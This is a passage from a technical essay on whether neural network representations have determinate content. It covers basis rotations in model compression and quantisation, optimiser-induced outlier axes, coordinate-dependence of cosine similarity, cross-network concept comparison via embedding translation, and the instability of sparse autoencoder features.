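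Attention blocks have a further freedom of coordinates. An attention block computes how much one position draws on another from the dot product of a query vector from the first and a key vector from the second. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) shows that rotating the queries and keys together leaves these products unchanged, and combines this with a rotation of the whole stream.

### Rotations in compressed language models

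SliceGPT uses the proof to make models smaller. It rotates the stream so that the axes follow the directions in which the activations vary most, then deletes the axes with the least variation, along with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices. Deleting up to 25 per cent of the parameters of LLAMA-2 70B left it with 99 per cent of its performance on a set of standard tasks. Because the rotation doesn't change the model's output, any loss in performance comes from the deletion.

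Quantisation compresses a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits, and rotation helps here too. One 4-bit scheme divides each activation vector by a seventh of its largest absolute value, then rounds every coordinate to a whole number. For the vector (28, 1, 1, 1), the divisor is 4, so each 1 becomes 0.25 and rounds to zero. Multiplying by 4 again gives (28, 0, 0, 0).

A Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same size, can rotate this vector to (15.5, 13.5, 13.5, 13.5). Rounding now causes little error. Scaling back up and reversing the rotation gives about (27.7, 1.1, 1.1, 1.1).

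Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, applied such rotations to the LLAMA-2 models. With weights, activations and stored attention vectors all rounded to 4 bits, the perplexity of the 70-billion-parameter model, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 3.32 to 3.79, and its average score on six tasks fell from 77.07 to 75.98. At 8 bits, where rounding errors are much smaller, the perplexity was 3.33, as we should expect if the rotation itself does no harm.

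Quantization with rotation can perform much better than methods without it. At 4 bits, SmoothQuant, which rescales coordinates without mixing them, raised the 7-billion-parameter model's perplexity from 5.47 to 83.12. QuaRot raised it to 8.37 with the same simple rounding of the weights, and to 6.10 with a better method.

QuaRot picks its rotation at random from a family of Hadamard matrices. According to *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026), the most widely deployed rotations are now learned. Methods such as SpinQuant and DartQuant search for a rotation suited to a particular model. In *ThinQuant*, Makni, Lucas and Mazumder (2026) speed up the search by using only a few hundred activation vectors, chosen because they are the most extreme in many directions. On Llama-3-70B at 4 bits, their rotation gave a perplexity of 5.63 after 12 minutes of calibration,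 against 7.55 after 111 minutes for DartQuant. They also compressed a 405-billion-parameter model.

These differences between rotations appear only after rounding. Rounding acts on each coordinate separately, as ReLU does, so its effect depends on the choice of axes. Two rotated copies of a model agree on every input before quantisation, but afterwards they are slightly different models and can have different strengths. In an experiment reported in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, training the rotation lowered a model's perplexity from 10.29 to 9.73 but also reduced its accuracy on a retrieval test by about 6 percentage points.

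### Why some axes of the stream are unusual

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that the axes of the residual stream look different from other directions, even though the model works equally well in any rotated basis. In a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates in its stream, they counted a coordinate as an outlier if its absolute value ever exceeded 6. A typical layer had between 20 and 60 outliers.

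They also measured kurtosis, which is high when a few values are much larger than the rest. If features pointed in random directions, the coordinates of an activation vector would follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers rotated the vectors at random.

Their experiments ruled out two explanations for the outliers. Removing the axis-dependent parts of LayerNorm did not remove the outliers. The model also did not seem to need special axes to cope with the limited precision of computer arithmetic, because rotating the trained model changed its test loss by less than the usual difference between training runs. Models trained with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks performed as well as the original, and their streams had no outliers.

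Elhage and colleagues provisionally blamed Adam, the algorithm that had adjusted the weights, after ruling out other explanations. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its entry in the gradient, which lists how strongly each weight affects the error. Adam divides each entry by a running estimate of that entry's usual size, so its steps depend on the axes.

Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1). On its first step, Adam divides each entry by its own size and moves along (1, 1). If we first rotate the pair of weights by 45 degrees anticlockwise, the gradient becomes about (1.41, 2.83), and Adam again moves along (1, 1). Rotating this step back gives about (1.41, 0), which is a different direction from the original (1, 1). Gradient descent would move along (3, 1) in both cases, after the same rotation back in the second.

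Later experiments support the explanation. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained small GPT-2 models with several algorithms and found a kurtosis of 140 with Adam, 70 with the related RMSProp and about 3 with gradient descent. When they modified Adam to work in a rotated basis, the outliers disappeared.

But changing the algorithm may not be enough. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured an excess kurtosis of 1,818.56 in a model trained with Adam, compared with zero for a bell curve. Many outliers remained when they replaced Adam with another algorithm, Muon. Excess kurtosis fell to 0.04 only when they also gave RMSNorm a single scale weight for all coordinates and added matrices that spread out any outliers from the embeddings.

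Kaul and colleagues suspect that the outlier coordinates are a by-product of training and do not correspond to any meaningful feature of the input, since the same ones stand out whatever the text is. A direction does not have to be an axis to be meaningful and, if they are right, being a privileged axis is not enough to make it meaningful.

A rotated model can still differ from the original in how it learns under Adam. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) reports an experiment on copies of a transformer that initially differed only by a rotation inside their attention blocks. Under gradient descent, the copies kept computing the same function. Under Adam, they began to diverge at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that compare queries with keys differed by 56 per cent. Someone who thinks that content depends partly on how a system would learn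 could count this as a difference between the copies, but it would not make the content of either one indeterminate.

### Stretching the vectors

Invertible maps other than rotations can change lengths and angles. RMSNorm rules out most of these maps in the residual stream, because stretching changes the lengths of different vectors by different factors. *DOTResize* (2025) handles this by splitting an invertible matrix into a rotation and a remainder, and passing only the rotation through the normalisation. The clearest examples of layers that allow any invertible map are those that feed directly into a matrix without normalisation, such as the last hidden layer of many image classifiers.

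Suppose such a layer produces *h*<sub>1</sub> = (1, 0) for one photograph and *h*<sub>2</sub> = (1, 1) for another. Their cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them, is

cos(*h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub>) = (*h*<sub>1</sub> · *h*<sub>2</sub>) / (|*h*<sub>1</sub>| |*h*<sub>2</sub>|) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71

Applying *D* = diag(1, 3) triples the second coordinate. The first vector stays at (1, 0) and the second becomes (1, 3), so the cosine between them falls to 1/√10, or about 0.32.

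A reader *w* = (2, 1) gave 2 for the first photograph and 3 for the second. To compensate for the stretch, we divide its second weight by 3, which gives *w*′ = (2, 1/3). For the second photograph, the new reading is

*w*′ · *Dh*<sub>2</sub> = 2 × 1 + 1/3 × 3 = 3

and the reading for the first is still 2. The angle between the photographs' vectors has changed a great deal, and the classifier gives the same answers.

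Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, applied an invertible map to a layer in each of two trained networks and changed the final matrix to compensate. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits from the Digits dataset, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine between two images' vectors changed by 0.1328 on average. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the average change was 0.0501.

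Cain also listed each image's ten nearest neighbours by cosine, before and after the map. The overlap between the two lists, which is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number in either list, averaged 0.7209 for Digits and 0.7228 for CIFAR-10. An average of 0.72 means that about one or two neighbours in ten changed, since two lists of ten that share eight have an overlap of 8/12, or 0.67. Cain therefore overstates the effect in reading the Digits figure as a change in roughly 28 per cent of neighbours.

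Stronger stretches had larger effects. When the map stretched one direction 20 times as much as another, the overlap for CIFAR-10 fell to about 0.63, and about 37 per cent of images had a new nearest neighbour. A pure rotation changed none of the cosines. Cain notes that the experiments cover only single layers of small networks, and that normalisation may limit the freedom of coordinates in transformers. Cain concludes that cosine similarity depends on the choice of coordinates, but does not conclude that the networks' content is indeterminate. The paper describes the original and transformed vectors as encoding identical information.

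Cain chose these maps by hand, but training can leave a similar choice open. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies linear recommendation models, which give each user and item a vector and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. Tripling one coordinate of every user vector and dividing the same coordinate of every item vector by 3 leaves all predictions unchanged.

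Whether training fixes the scale depends on the penalty used. One common penalty applies only to the product of the two sets of weights, so every such rescaling is an equally good solution. In one special case, an allowed rescaling makes the cosine similarity between any two different items zero. Another common penalty applies to the two sets separately and fixes the scale, so the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these unique cosines are the best measure of similarity in meaning. They derive their results only for linear models but expect similar problems in deep networks, and they advise against using cosine similarity blindly.

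Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the training causes the problem. If training keeps every item vector at length 1, rescaling the coordinates would change some of those lengths unless the vectors were specially arranged, so the freedom to rescale disappears. Normalising the vectors after training does not help, because the arbitrary scale has already affected their directions. This is a good reply to the claim that cosines are always arbitrary, but a cosine can be unique without measuring similarity in meaning.

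### From coordinates to content

The freedom to rotate or stretch a layer would threaten its content if content stayed attached to the old coordinates. Suppose *h*<sub>2</sub> = (1, 1) stood for cats before the stretch, and photographs of cats now produce (1, 3). Then (1, 1) would still stand for cats, even though photographs of cats no longer produce it and later layers no longer use it for cats, and (1, 3) would still stand for whatever it did before.

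Ashkboos and colleagues took five minutes to rotate LLAMA-2 70B before quantising it. If content stayed with the coordinates, the rotation would have scrambled what the model's internal states stand for without changing its answers at all. No theory that bases content on a state's causes or its use supports this result, because the rotation moved both the causes and the uses to the new vectors.

The alternative is to move the content assignment *c* together with the vehicle and the reader, as in the earlier quarter turn:

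*c*′(*Dv*) = *c*(*v*) for an activation vector *v*

*c*′(*D*<sup>−T</sup>*w*) = *c*(*w*) for a reader *w*

The vector (1, 3) now stands for cats, and the reader (2, 1/3) detects whatever (2, 1) detected before. The same method works for equivalent codes that are not related by a rotation, as long as the readers change to match.

The argument doesn't assume that the assignment *c* was the right one. The rule pairs each possible assignment for the original network with exactly one for the transformed network, so the number of equally good assignments is the same before and after the change, whether it is one or five. Changing the basis therefore neither creates nor removes indeterminacy.

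The stretched classifier shows that a high cosine between two vectors is not enough, on its own, to infer that a model treats two things as similar. Many researchers make this inference, so the view that content consists in Euclidean angles deserves more respect than the previous one. On this view, a vector stands for cats because of the angles it makes with the vectors for dogs, lorries and everything else. But the vectors for the two photographs have a cosine of 0.71 in the original classifier and 0.32 in the stretched copy, which gives the same answers. A researcher who takes 0.71 as evidence that the classifier treats the photographs alike has to explain this difference, and would need evidence about use, for example that later layers respond to the two vectors in similar ways.

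Even so, this does not show that content is indeterminate. Each network has definite weights, so the angles between its activation vectors are also definite. If content consisted in those angles, the original and the stretched classifier would have different but determinate contents. If we also assume that two networks with the same outputs and matching internal steps must have the same content, then content cannot consist in the angles, because they differ between the two classifiers.

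### Which relations to count

A structural theory has to choose which relations among vehicles count. Many survive any invertible map:

| Relation | After a rotation | After a general invertible map |
|---|---|---|
| The value that a suitably adjusted reader gives | Same | Same |
| One vector being a particular weighted sum of others | Same | Same |
| Equal differences, such as king − man = queen − woman | Same | Same |
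| The number of dimensions that a set of vectors spans | Same | Same |
| Lengths, angles and distances | Same | Can change |
| Nearest neighbours | Same | Can change |
| Which vectors have a large first coordinate | Can change | Can change |

Angles can also stay the same if we change the rule for measuring them. An inner product, such as the ordinary dot product, takes two vectors and gives a number from which we can calculate lengths and angles. After tripling the second coordinate, we can compensate by dividing the second term of the dot product by 9. The inner product of (1, 0) and (1, 3) is then 1, their lengths are 1 and √2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.71 again.

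This moves the problem to the original network, where we need a reason to prefer the ordinary dot product. Sometimes we can find one in how the network was trained. Models such as CLIP, which matches images with captions, normalise their vectors and compare them by cosine during training. To stretch those vectors without changing the output, an engineer would also have to rewrite the comparison, so the cosine is part of how the system works. This reason does not apply when the network doesn't use the cosine and only an analyst calculates it.

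For other cases, researchers have proposed inner products that do not depend on the starting basis. Cain suggests whitening, which rescales a layer so that its activations vary equally in every direction. This amounts to measuring angles with the inner product *u*<sup>T</sup>Σ<sup>−1</sup>*v*, where the matrix Σ records how the coordinates vary together across a set of inputs. An invertible map *A* changes Σ to *A*Σ*A*<sup>T</sup>, and the changes cancel:

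(*Au*)<sup>T</sup>(*A*Σ*A*<sup>T</sup>)<sup>−1</sup>(*Av*) = *u*<sup>T</sup>Σ<sup>−1</sup>*v*

The whitened cosine still depends on which photographs we choose for calculating Σ. If we calculate Σ from *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> alone, without subtracting the mean, the whitened cosine between them is 0. Adding a third photograph with the vector (0, 1) raises it to 0.5. Both figures are the same before and after the stretch.

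In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023), Park, Choe and Veitch propose a more principled choice for language models, the causal inner product. It makes two concept directions perpendicular when the concepts can vary independently, such as a word's language and the gender of the person it refers to. They estimate it from how the model's output word vectors vary across the vocabulary, using the same kind of formula as whitening. Angles measured with it do not change when the layer is stretched. But its definition already relies on concepts and the directions that represent them, so it cannot be what gives those directions their content.

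## Comparing concepts between networks with different axes

So far, each comparison has been between a network and a rewritten copy of itself, with a known matrix connecting the old axes to the new ones. Two separately trained networks come with no such matrix. They may have different neurons and different numbers of dimensions, so there may be no way to pair off their axes. There may still be a fact about whether they share a concept such as "red".

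### Concepts as positions in a space

In 1989 the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a position in a network's activation space, and that the closer two concepts are, the more similar their meanings. On this view, the concept of a dog lies near the concept of a wolf and far from the concept of a lightbulb.

The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore called this "state-space semantics" and attacked it in 1992. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, quote the central passage. Fodor and Lepore argue there that if two concepts are similar when they have similar positions in the same space, we need to know when two people have the same space. The spaces must at least have the same dimensions, which are supposed to stand for properties that matter to meaning. To match the dimensions, we would have to know that one in the first person's head means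 the same as one in the second's. They comment that "this is surely just the old semantic identity problem back again".

According to Laakso and Cottrell, Fodor and Lepore objected that Churchland's theory makes the content of each thought depend on the content of all the person's other thoughts, which would make communication and language learning impossible. Because this objection assumes that people do communicate, it is an objection to Churchland's theory, not to shared meaning. Fodor and Lepore did not conclude that there is no fact about whether people share concepts.

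### Colour networks with different senses

Laakso and Cottrell accepted that a point's meaning depends on its relations to other points. They proposed comparing two spaces by the distances between points within each space, and they held that this doesn't require matching the spaces' dimensions.

Suppose one network has two neurons in its middle layer and another has three, and we show both networks the same three colour samples:

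| Sample | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Yellow | (3, 0) | (1, 1, 7) |
| Blue | (0, 4) | (1, 9, 1) |

In the first network, the distances are 3 from red to yellow, 4 from red to blue and 5 from yellow to blue. In the second, they are 6, 8 and 10. Each distance has doubled, so the correlation between the two lists is exactly 1, although no axis in one network corresponds to an axis in the other by name or number. Shifting, rotating or uniformly enlarging either space would not change the correlation. Stretching one axis would, so the method has the same problem as angles, described in the previous section.

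To try this out, the researchers trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The data were readings of each sample's light at different wavelengths, and the networks received them in one of four encodings:

- **Real:** 12 readings, each scaled to a number between 0 and 1.
- **Binary:** the same 12 readings, each written as eight binary digits.
- **Gaussian:** the same 12 readings, each spread over five inputs as a bump centred on its value.
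- **Sequential:** only the sample's position in the list, so that sample 345 became (0.3, 0.4, 0.5).

They thought of the encodings as the sense organs of different species. For each encoding, they trained five networks with three middle-layer neurons, each starting from different random weights. Correlations between networks with the same encoding were above 0.87. Correlations between networks with different encodings were all above 0.8 for the real, binary and Gaussian encodings, and somewhat lower between any of these and the sequential encoding.

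Some of the input encodings were rather similar to begin with. Distances among the real inputs had a correlation of nearly 1 with distances among the Gaussian inputs, and about 0.6 with distances among the binary ones. Distances among the sequential inputs were almost uncorrelated with the others, so the sequential encoding is the best test, and it produced the weakest agreement. It was also less arbitrary than it looks, because the list was sorted by colour.

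A second experiment varied the number of middle-layer neurons from one to ten. Networks with one or two failed to learn. Among those with three to ten, the average correlation between networks with the same encoding was 0.934 for both the real and sequential encodings. Correlations with distances among the inputs averaged only 0.232 and 0.333, so the networks were not simply copying their inputs. But the correlation between the real and sequential networks was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell think shorter training was the most likely reason. Even so, networks can learn the same five categories but arrange the samples quite differently.

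Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, extended the method to a wider range of networks. Colour networks consistently developed arrangements that matched human judgements, but in networks that recognised faces, the relations between categories could vary from one network to another and did not always reflect intuitive similarity.

In a 1998 article, Churchland welcomed the colour experiments as an answer to Fodor and Lepore. If networks with different inputs and different numbers of neurons can arrange their points in similar shapes, people with different brains can have similar concepts.

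### Translating between encoders without examples

Laakso and Cottrell had to know which colour sample produced each point. Recent methods don't need this. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes vec2vec, a system that translates between text encoders. A text encoder turns a passage into a single vector, called an embedding, which search programs use to find passages with similar meanings.

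In the main experiments, vec2vec learned from a million embeddings from each of two encoders. The two sets of embeddings came from different texts, so there were no matching pairs. The researchers assumed only that the texts were of the same general kind, such as English prose.

The system carries a vector from the first encoder into a shared space, then out into the second encoder's space. Training imposes four demands on it:

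1. A rival network should be unable to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, or to tell which encoder a vector in the shared space came from.
2. A vector that enters the shared space and returns to its own encoder's space should come back unchanged.
3. A vector that goes to the other encoder's space and back should also come back unchanged.
4. Dot products between vectors should be the same after translation as before.

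For one pair of encoders, removing the third demand, the fourth, or the shared-space part of the first reduced accuracy from 91 per cent to zero.

To measure accuracy, Jha and colleagues translated embeddings in batches of 8,192 texts and ranked the second encoder's true embeddings by their cosine similarity to each translation. A perfect translation ranks the right text first, while random guessing ranks it about 4,096th on average.

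| Encoders | Texts | Right text ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stella to GTE | Questions and Wikipedia answers | 100% | 1.00 |
| GTR to GTE | Questions and Wikipedia answers | 93% | 2.31 |
| E5 to GTR | Questions and Wikipedia answers | 82% | 2.56 |
| GTR to GTE | Medical records | 12% | 279.56 |
| GTR to E5 | Medical records | 1% | 1,413.80 |
| CLIP to Granite | Questions and Wikipedia answers | 72% | 4.46 |
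| GTE to CLIP | Questions and Wikipedia answers | 0% | 3,233.41 |

The perfect score in the first row is unimpressive because Stella and GTE derive from the same earlier model, and their embeddings matched perfectly without translation. GTR and GTE have no such common origin, and their score without translation was zero. The system did less well on medical records, which are unlike its training texts, and with CLIP, which was also trained on images. Results also depended on the random starting weights. For unrelated encoders, only 3 of 15 training runs reached 80 per cent accuracy within the time allowed, compared with 14 of 15 for related ones.

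Average cosine similarity is a poor measure of success here. For GTR to GTE, an older matching method produced vectors with an average cosine of 0.85 to the correct ones, against 0.87 for vec2vec, but it almost never ranked the right text first. Its cosine was probably still high because all of an encoder's embeddings share a large component. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) estimates that this component accounts for 30 to 70 per cent of an embedding's length.

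Dar removed the common component and found that a single matrix, close to a rotation, was enough to translate between encoders. The method first sorts each encoder's embeddings into 20 clusters and measures the cosine between each pair of cluster centres. It then looks for the way of pairing one encoder's clusters with the other's that makes the two tables of cosines agree best, which is in effect a search for an approximate isomorphism. The paired clusters serve as landmarks. If two embeddings, one from each encoder, have similar cosines to the corresponding landmarks, their texts probably have similar meanings. The method calculates a rotation from these matches, applies it, finds better matches and repeats.

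This took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec took between one and seven days on a graphics processor. The faster method ranked the right text first at least 96 per cent of the time for every pair among five encoders, in both directions. One pair needed 30 clusters instead of 20, and runs that went wrong still reached about 90 per cent.

However, the encoders are not exact rotated copies of each other. After the best translation, the average cosine between a translated embedding and the correct one was between 0.49 and 0.71, or angles of roughly 45 to 61 degrees. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, that is close enough to pick out the right text among thousands, but the encoders could still differ considerably.

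### How much geometry different models share

Jha and colleagues regard their results as strong evidence that text encoders converge on a universal geometry. They limit this conjecture to networks with the same training objective and the same kind of data. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the broader and better-known Platonic Representation Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow, even if they are trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text.

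Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the usual measures of similarity exaggerate this convergence. Some scores rise with the number of dimensions even when two models are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score by luck. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that they no longer matched across models, repeated the whole comparison, and counted only similarity above what shuffling produced.

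Most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. The networks still matched in which inputs were closest to which, but the distances between those neighbours did not converge in the same way.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changed two things at once. The measures of neighbours were local and ignored exact distances, while the measures of overall geometry were global and depended on them. To separate the two, the paper also compares minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the points, so it describes the overall layout, and we can count the links two models share while ignoring their lengths. By this measure, the global layout converged too. When the distances also had to agree, the similarity weakened both locally and globally,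 and larger models showed less and less of an advantage.

These findings are a problem for Laakso and Cottrell's criterion, under which points in two spaces represent the same thing if and only if they stand in the same distance relations. Image and language models would often fail that test but would do better on one that compares only neighbours. The findings conflict less with the translation results, which come mostly from text encoders with similar training.

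In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) argue that embeddings from text, images, sound and brain recordings already share a common structure, whether or not they are converging. The studies they survey vary widely in strength. In one, a program matched images with words without any paired examples and classified 51.1 per cent of a standard set of photographs correctly, where guessing would give 10 per cent. This is good evidence of a shared structure. In another, the correlation between a language model's word similarities and those in people's brain responses averaged only 0.086, which is far from the near-isomorphism that Ramidi and Scharp suggest.

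They reject the idea that the shared structure reveals the fundamental nature of reality. The English and Portuguese words for "dragon" have similar positions in their embedding spaces, close to the words for "serpent" and "monster", even though dragons don't exist. They also acknowledge that the embedding methods may impose some of the uniformity, and that all the data come from humans living on Earth.

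Newer work applies unpaired alignment to other kinds of data. *From Pairwise to Collective* (2026) uses collections of encoders to align images with language more reliably, and *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) looks for a shared space in brain recordings.

### Sameness without shared coordinates

The argument at the start of this section is that because two networks have different axes, no fact settles whether they share a concept. Its missing premise is that having the same content requires having the same coordinates. Taken literally, this premise implies that two networks with different coordinates definitely do not share a concept, so there would be a fact of the matter. To reach indeterminacy, a defender has to say that a common set of axes is the only possible standard of comparison, so that without one the question has no answer.

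A small change to a colour network shows what is wrong with both versions of the premise. Suppose we add a fourth neuron, which is always zero, to the network's three-neuron middle layer, so that the activation vector (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) becomes (0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0). We then rotate all four axes and adjust the outgoing weights so that every output stays the same. The layer now has four dimensions instead of three, and none of its axes matches an old one. The literal premise implies that the network no longer shares any concepts with its earlier self. The defender's version leaves open whether it does, even though we know exactly which new vector replaced each old one.

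Separate training can produce the same kind of difference. *DuoJEPA* (2026) points out that LeJEPA, a method for training encoders without labelled data, constrains the distribution of the embeddings it trains on but not their orientation.

Fodor and Lepore asked for dimensions with the same meaning, which is more careful than the missing premise that the numbers must be the same. Their demand is reasonable if a concept gets its meaning from its position along meaningful axes. Laakso and Cottrell answer by dropping the axes from the theory and keeping the distances. Theories based on causes or functions don't need axes either, since they can compare states by whether the same things trigger them in each network, or by whether they do the same job.

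A good translation between separately trained networks may not exist. Its absence would be a fact about the two networks, and on some theories their concepts would then differ. But a search can also miss a good translation that does exist. When vec2vec translated from GTR to E5, it ranked the right text first 84 per cent of the time. Dar's method later reached 98 per cent with the same two encoders, so a better translation already existed when vec2vec missed it.

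Similarity also comes in degrees, and nobody has a principled cut-off between correlations of 0.3 and 0.934 above which two networks have the same concept. So some comparisons may have no definite answer. But each network's concept of red can still have a definite content, even if it is vague whether the two concepts are similar enough to count as the same.

### What a translation leaves open

Fodor and Lepore (1999) returned to the dispute in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* and considered the proposal that similarity of meaning might be enough if sameness of meaning can't be preserved. Similar geometry faces a further difficulty whether we want sameness or similarity, because it doesn't yet settle what the points are about.

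Let *T* be a perfect translation from network A to network B, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be their content assignments. If each vector in A has the same target as its translation in B, then

*c*<sub>B</sub>(*Tv*) = *c*<sub>A</sub>(*v*) for every vehicle *v*.

Suppose this holds when a certain direction in A and its translation in B both stand for animal-likeness. Now apply one relabelling *p* to the targets of both networks, so that both directions stand for furriness. The equation becomes

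*p*(*c*<sub>B</sub>(*Tv*)) = *p*(*c*<sub>A</sub>(*v*)),

which is true whenever the original was. The translation requires the two labels to change together but gives no reason to prefer one label to the other. A third network that agreed with both would not help, since we could relabel all three.

Churchland has a partial reply. In Townsend's summary, he also holds that relations among a trained network's states reflect relations in the domain of its task, and that the network's processing is sensitive to them. This connects the geometry to something outside the network. How much it narrows down what the network's states represent depends on whether other domains have the same structure.

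A thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raises the same difficulty. An octopus taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages, but has never seen the coconuts they write about. Ramidi and Scharp reply that the octopus could use a camera to build a space of image embeddings, find a translation between that space and the islanders' words, and so work out what the words refer to. This works only if the octopus already knows what the vectors in one of the spaces refer to, because the translation can only extend that knowledge to the other space.

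Ramidi and Scharp hold that representations are about things in the world because those things played a part, often indirectly, in creating them. For example, a dog causes both a photograph and a description, and the embeddings of each inherit a connection to the dog. A theory of this kind has to explain which of a photograph's many causes is its target, but it has the advantage of using facts outside the two embedding spaces instead of relying on geometry alone.

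The security risk that Jha and colleagues wanted to expose depends on outside knowledge in the same way. Someone who steals a database of embeddings from an unknown encoder can translate them into the space of a known one and recover information about the original texts. For some pairs of encoders, a language model judged that information had leaked from as many as 80 per cent of a sample of corporate emails. The translation is useful to the thief because anyone can run the known encoder on texts of their choice and see which vectors they produce. If the thief had two stolen databases and no access to either encoder, vec2vec could still match the vectors, but the thief would not learn from the match what kind of texts they came from.

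## Different features from different seeds and methods

To compare concepts across networks, we first have to know which directions to compare. Researchers usually search for them with automatic methods, and two searches of the same layer can return different lists of features. In some experiments the lists differ a great deal. The differences have several causes, and most of them could arise even in a network whose states have definite content. Some people nevertheless infer from them that the network has no determinate features, and therefore no determinate concepts.

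### Writing an activation vector as a sparse sum

The usual search tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns from the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector *h* with *n* coordinates into a longer list of *m* coefficients, none of them negative and nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each coefficient *z<sub>i</sub>* by a learned direction *a<sub>i</sub>* and adds the results:

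*h* ≈ *z*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub> + … + *z<sub>m</sub>a<sub>m</sub>*

(The decoder also adds a constant vector, which doesn't matter here.) The learned directions form a dictionary, and each direction with its coefficient is a feature. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the main part of what training minimises as

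|*h* − *ĥ*|² + *λS*(*z*)

where *ĥ* is the reconstructed vector, *S*(*z*) penalises lists with too many active coefficients, and *λ* sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy.

A dictionary usually has many more directions than the layer has dimensions, so it is not a new basis. In a basis, every vector has exactly one list of coordinates. With the three dictionary directions *a*<sub>1</sub> = (1, 0), *a*<sub>2</sub> = (0, 1) and *a*<sub>3</sub> = (0.8, 0.6), the vector (0.8, 0.6) can be written as 0.8*a*<sub>1</sub> + 0.6*a*<sub>2</sub> or as *a*<sub>3</sub> alone. The sparsity penalty is lower for the version with the single term *a*<sub>3</sub>.

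Rotating the layer doesn't affect the choice between dictionaries. A rotation *R* turns *h* into *Rh* and each direction *a<sub>i</sub>* into *Ra<sub>i</sub>*, and the coefficients stay the same. Any dictionary for the original layer can therefore be rotated with it and remain just as accurate and sparse. So coordinate freedom doesn't explain why two autoencoders learn different features from the same layer.

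Requiring sparsity can remove some of the freedom to choose a basis. Suppose every activation vector in a layer is a multiple of either (1, 0) or (0, 1). Axes turned by 45 degrees can describe the same vectors, but each vector then has two nonzero coefficients instead of one.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) proved a general result of this kind in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. Suppose that a dictionary of *M* directions reconstructs every activation vector exactly, with at most *K* active at a time. Suppose also that the inputs use every combination of *K* directions in many proportions, and that the directions are different enough that a small group of them can't cancel out. Then any dictionary that meets the same conditions, with at most *M* directions and at most *K* active at a time, has the same directions, possibly in a different order. A dictionary with fewer than *M* directions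 must sometimes use at least 2*K* at once.

The theorem assumes that an exact sparse dictionary exists, which nobody has shown for a real language model. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a sceptic could take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the assumption.

### The same layer with a different seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders that differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights. Each had 32,768 directions and was trained on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

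The features in a dictionary have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs the features of two dictionaries one to one and maximizes the average cosine between partners. They ran it once on the encoders' vectors and once on the decoders'. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7. By this standard, the two dictionaries shared 42 per cent of their features. Dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent.

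They then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia. On average, about 35 per cent of a dictionary's features still appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features were easy to describe. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. This description predicted its activity well, but its partner in the other dictionary was almost unrelated to it.

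Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete and universal list of the features the model uses. They trace the disagreement to the training objective, which has many local optima, or solutions that no small change can improve. Their conclusion is about what autoencoders find, and they don't claim that the model has no determinate concepts.

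Agreement depends heavily on the settings. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with smaller dictionaries, longer training and an older kind of sparsity penalty. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports an extreme case, an autoencoder with only 15 directions. Over five training runs on the model ORZ-7B, an average of 93.3 per cent of its features matched between runs. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that often less than half of features survive a change of seed, and recommends reporting this share alongside the reconstruction error.

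### Larger dictionaries that split and recombine features

Dictionary size also affects which features are found. Anthropic found that a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into three in a larger dictionary. One was active on letters, one on digits and one on encoded text.

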